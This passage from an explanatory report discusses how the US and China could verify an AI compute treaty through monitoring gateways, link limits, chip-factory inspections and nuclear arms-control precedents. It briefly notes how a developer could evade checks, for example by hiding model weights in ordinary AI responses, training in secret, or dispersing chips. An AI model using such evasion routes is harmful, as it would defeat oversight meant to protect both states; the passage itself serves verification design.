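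Neither government has to trust a processor the other supplies. Simple glass splitters let each side watch the light signals from the other's equipment. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number in secret, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, but nobody has yet tested the whole system. In the worst case, the owner of a 200,000-chip cluster could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days by hiding it in ordinary AI responses. The gateway also cannot stop a developer from secretly training a model and using it inside the building.

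Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128-chip groups with fast internal links and very slow external ones. A model with a trillion parameters may produce about two terabytes of corrections at each training step, while a page of generated text takes only a few kilobytes. Slow links can therefore carry answers to users but would badly delay training across many groups. This works with any chip, but countries could disagree about the group size. A limit of 128 would force Huawei to break up its 384-chip CloudMatrix but leave Nvidia's 72-chip system intact. The method will also become less effective if developers learn to train well over slow connections.

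If nothing else convinced the other side, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that the owner could switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. This works on every chip, but the owner loses all the income from running them. Because it also goes far beyond what a notice rule requires, it would make more sense as a temporary measure during a dispute.

None of these methods will find an undeclared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A single site large enough to complete the run in a reasonable time would need much more power than that, but its owner could instead spread the chips over many buildings. The extra electricity that Huawei's chips need would make a secret Chinese site somewhat easier to spot.

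### Declaring and inspecting chip factories

The best protection against hidden data centres is to track chips from the factory. Each government would declare the plants that make AI processors and high-bandwidth memory, and those that assemble them into finished accelerators. Inspectors would look for undeclared production lines and install cameras. They would record each accelerator, seal the shipment and check the seal when the shipment arrived at a declared data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each major bloc could keep at least one representative at the plant at all times.

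Inspectors could count finished accelerators as they leave the factory, without seeing how many chips failed during production. This would provide the total required for the treaty while keeping China's production yields secret from the United States. But someone could divert unfinished processors before assembly, so inspectors would still want occasional access to the factory.

American chips would be hard to verify because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, whose government would be unlikely to let Chinese officials inspect its most valuable factories. China would probably refuse to sign an inspection agreement with Taiwan, because doing so would treat Taiwan as a separate state. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) recommends neutral third-party inspectors for rivals that distrust each other, and this might be the only workable arrangement. The paper also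 concludes that no single technique protects well enough against sabotage during design and manufacture, so even neutral inspectors would need several methods.

Because the supply chains are separate, inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories, though they could count Huawei's Ascend chips there more easily than smuggled Nvidia chips. Only three of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include inspections of chip factories. That seems too few if half the market a treaty would cover lies outside TSMC's supply chain.

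### How nuclear inspectors learned to trust their equipment

Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. Like the notice rule, the treaty depended on accurate measurement near a numerical limit. American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1990. A joint experiment in 1988 helped by letting each country's scientists take instruments to the other's test site and measure an explosion there, so they did not have to accept the host's readings.

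Missile inspections raised fears of spying. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. The Americans wanted to X-ray missile containers because one section of a permitted missile looked very similar to part of a banned one. Soviet officials worried about what else the images would show. In March 1990, missiles left the factory unscanned until the two governments agreed on how to use the X-ray machine.

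Inspecting AI chips is most like measuring warheads, because in both cases the inspected country wants to reveal almost nothing. From 1996 to 2002, American and Russian scientists worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on equipment that would measure plutonium in a closed container and show only a green or red light. The owner had to be sure that the device leaked no secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that the green light was not fake. The governments never used the system for real inspections.

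Later researchers tried to solve this by using very simple equipment. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a measuring device around a 1970s processor of the kind used in the Apple II computer. The processor had only a few thousand transistors, large enough to see under an ordinary microscope, and its makers could hardly have sabotaged it for a use nobody had thought of. The same approach might work for a power meter at a data centre, but it would not work for a processor that must follow everything an AI chip does.

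AI inspectors have a harder job than nuclear arms inspectors in some ways. Plutonium gives off radiation whether or not its owner cooperates, but a training run leaves no lasting trace in a chip once someone clears its memory. A suitcase holding hundreds of processors is also much easier to sneak past a gate than a missile. But a very large training run lasts for weeks and uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors have more than one chance to notice it.

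Ansari argues that AI equipment should meet a standard like the IAEA's, under which inspectors can detect tampering with a device even if they could not have prevented it. This is a more realistic goal than an unbreakable chip, but it requires inspectors to return often enough. For the notice rule, they would have to return well before a hidden run could finish.

### Whether separate hardware makes a treaty harder

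The argument against import restrictions is that they prevent Washington from requiring monitoring features in China's chips without waiting for Beijing to sign a treaty. Engineers would also have to adapt network taps, power measurements and facilities for re-running computations to both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, and then to chips from other Chinese makers.

But a supplier's power to impose checks works in only one direction. Washington might learn from Nvidia's chips what Chinese companies were doing, but Beijing would not get trustworthy information about American data centres, so China would have had little reason to accept such an arrangement as a treaty. Even if every chip in the world comes from Nvidia, the two sides need equipment that neither controls alone if they are to check each other.

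Separate industries may also make verification easier. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could catch a backdoor in one supplier's device by running the same calculation on another supplier's device. This works only if the suppliers have not coordinated, and Huawei and Nvidia are unlikely to cooperate on sabotage. The duplicated guarantee processor uses the same idea.

This second case seems stronger for a treaty with mutual checks. Import restrictions mainly remove a form of American monitoring that China was never likely to accept for long. They do make verification harder, but mostly for methods that read signals from inside the chips. Inspection, gateway monitoring and factory counts need much less adaptation.

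Separation is less certain to lead anyone to build open, jointly inspected equipment. This work has received little funding. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, about the price of 150 H200s, and between $2 million and $10 million expected in 2025 for related hardware. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple, two designers of those guarantees, call for a publicly backed, open research programme.

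Current trials also focus on American chips. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a hardware company that sells its expertise in this field, describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing is testing other methods on H100 servers, while a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the results. These trials can reveal basic weaknesses, but China would want to see the methods work on Ascend chips, preferably in tests that its own engineers helped to run.

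### Chinese views and official talks

Some Chinese researchers support work on verification. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese experts joined Western colleagues in calling for research that would let states check one another's claims about AI safety. On November 24, 2026, Lu Chuanying, Wang Dong and other Chinese scholars published a paper on verification with Western co-authors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier cases of cooperation to argue that verification could widen the scope for cooperation on risks that cross borders. These Chinese contributions do not commit the Chinese government, but officials in both countries can use them as a starting point.

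China's record on other treaties suggests which verification methods it might resist. It has accepted international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But in the 1990s negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban, it opposed letting countries use their own intelligence to trigger inspections, because this would favor states with better satellites and spies. China would probably also object to giving American intelligence a formal role in an AI treaty, although both countries would keep spying.

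The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though not publicly about how to verify an agreement. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that after a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. The dialogue will cover risks and benefits, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text used "AI".

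As of early December 2026, there was no public account of what the November dialogue had achieved. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that month that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). That promise would be much harder to verify than a notice rule, because inspectors would need to know how commanders use AI, and counting chips would reveal little about that.
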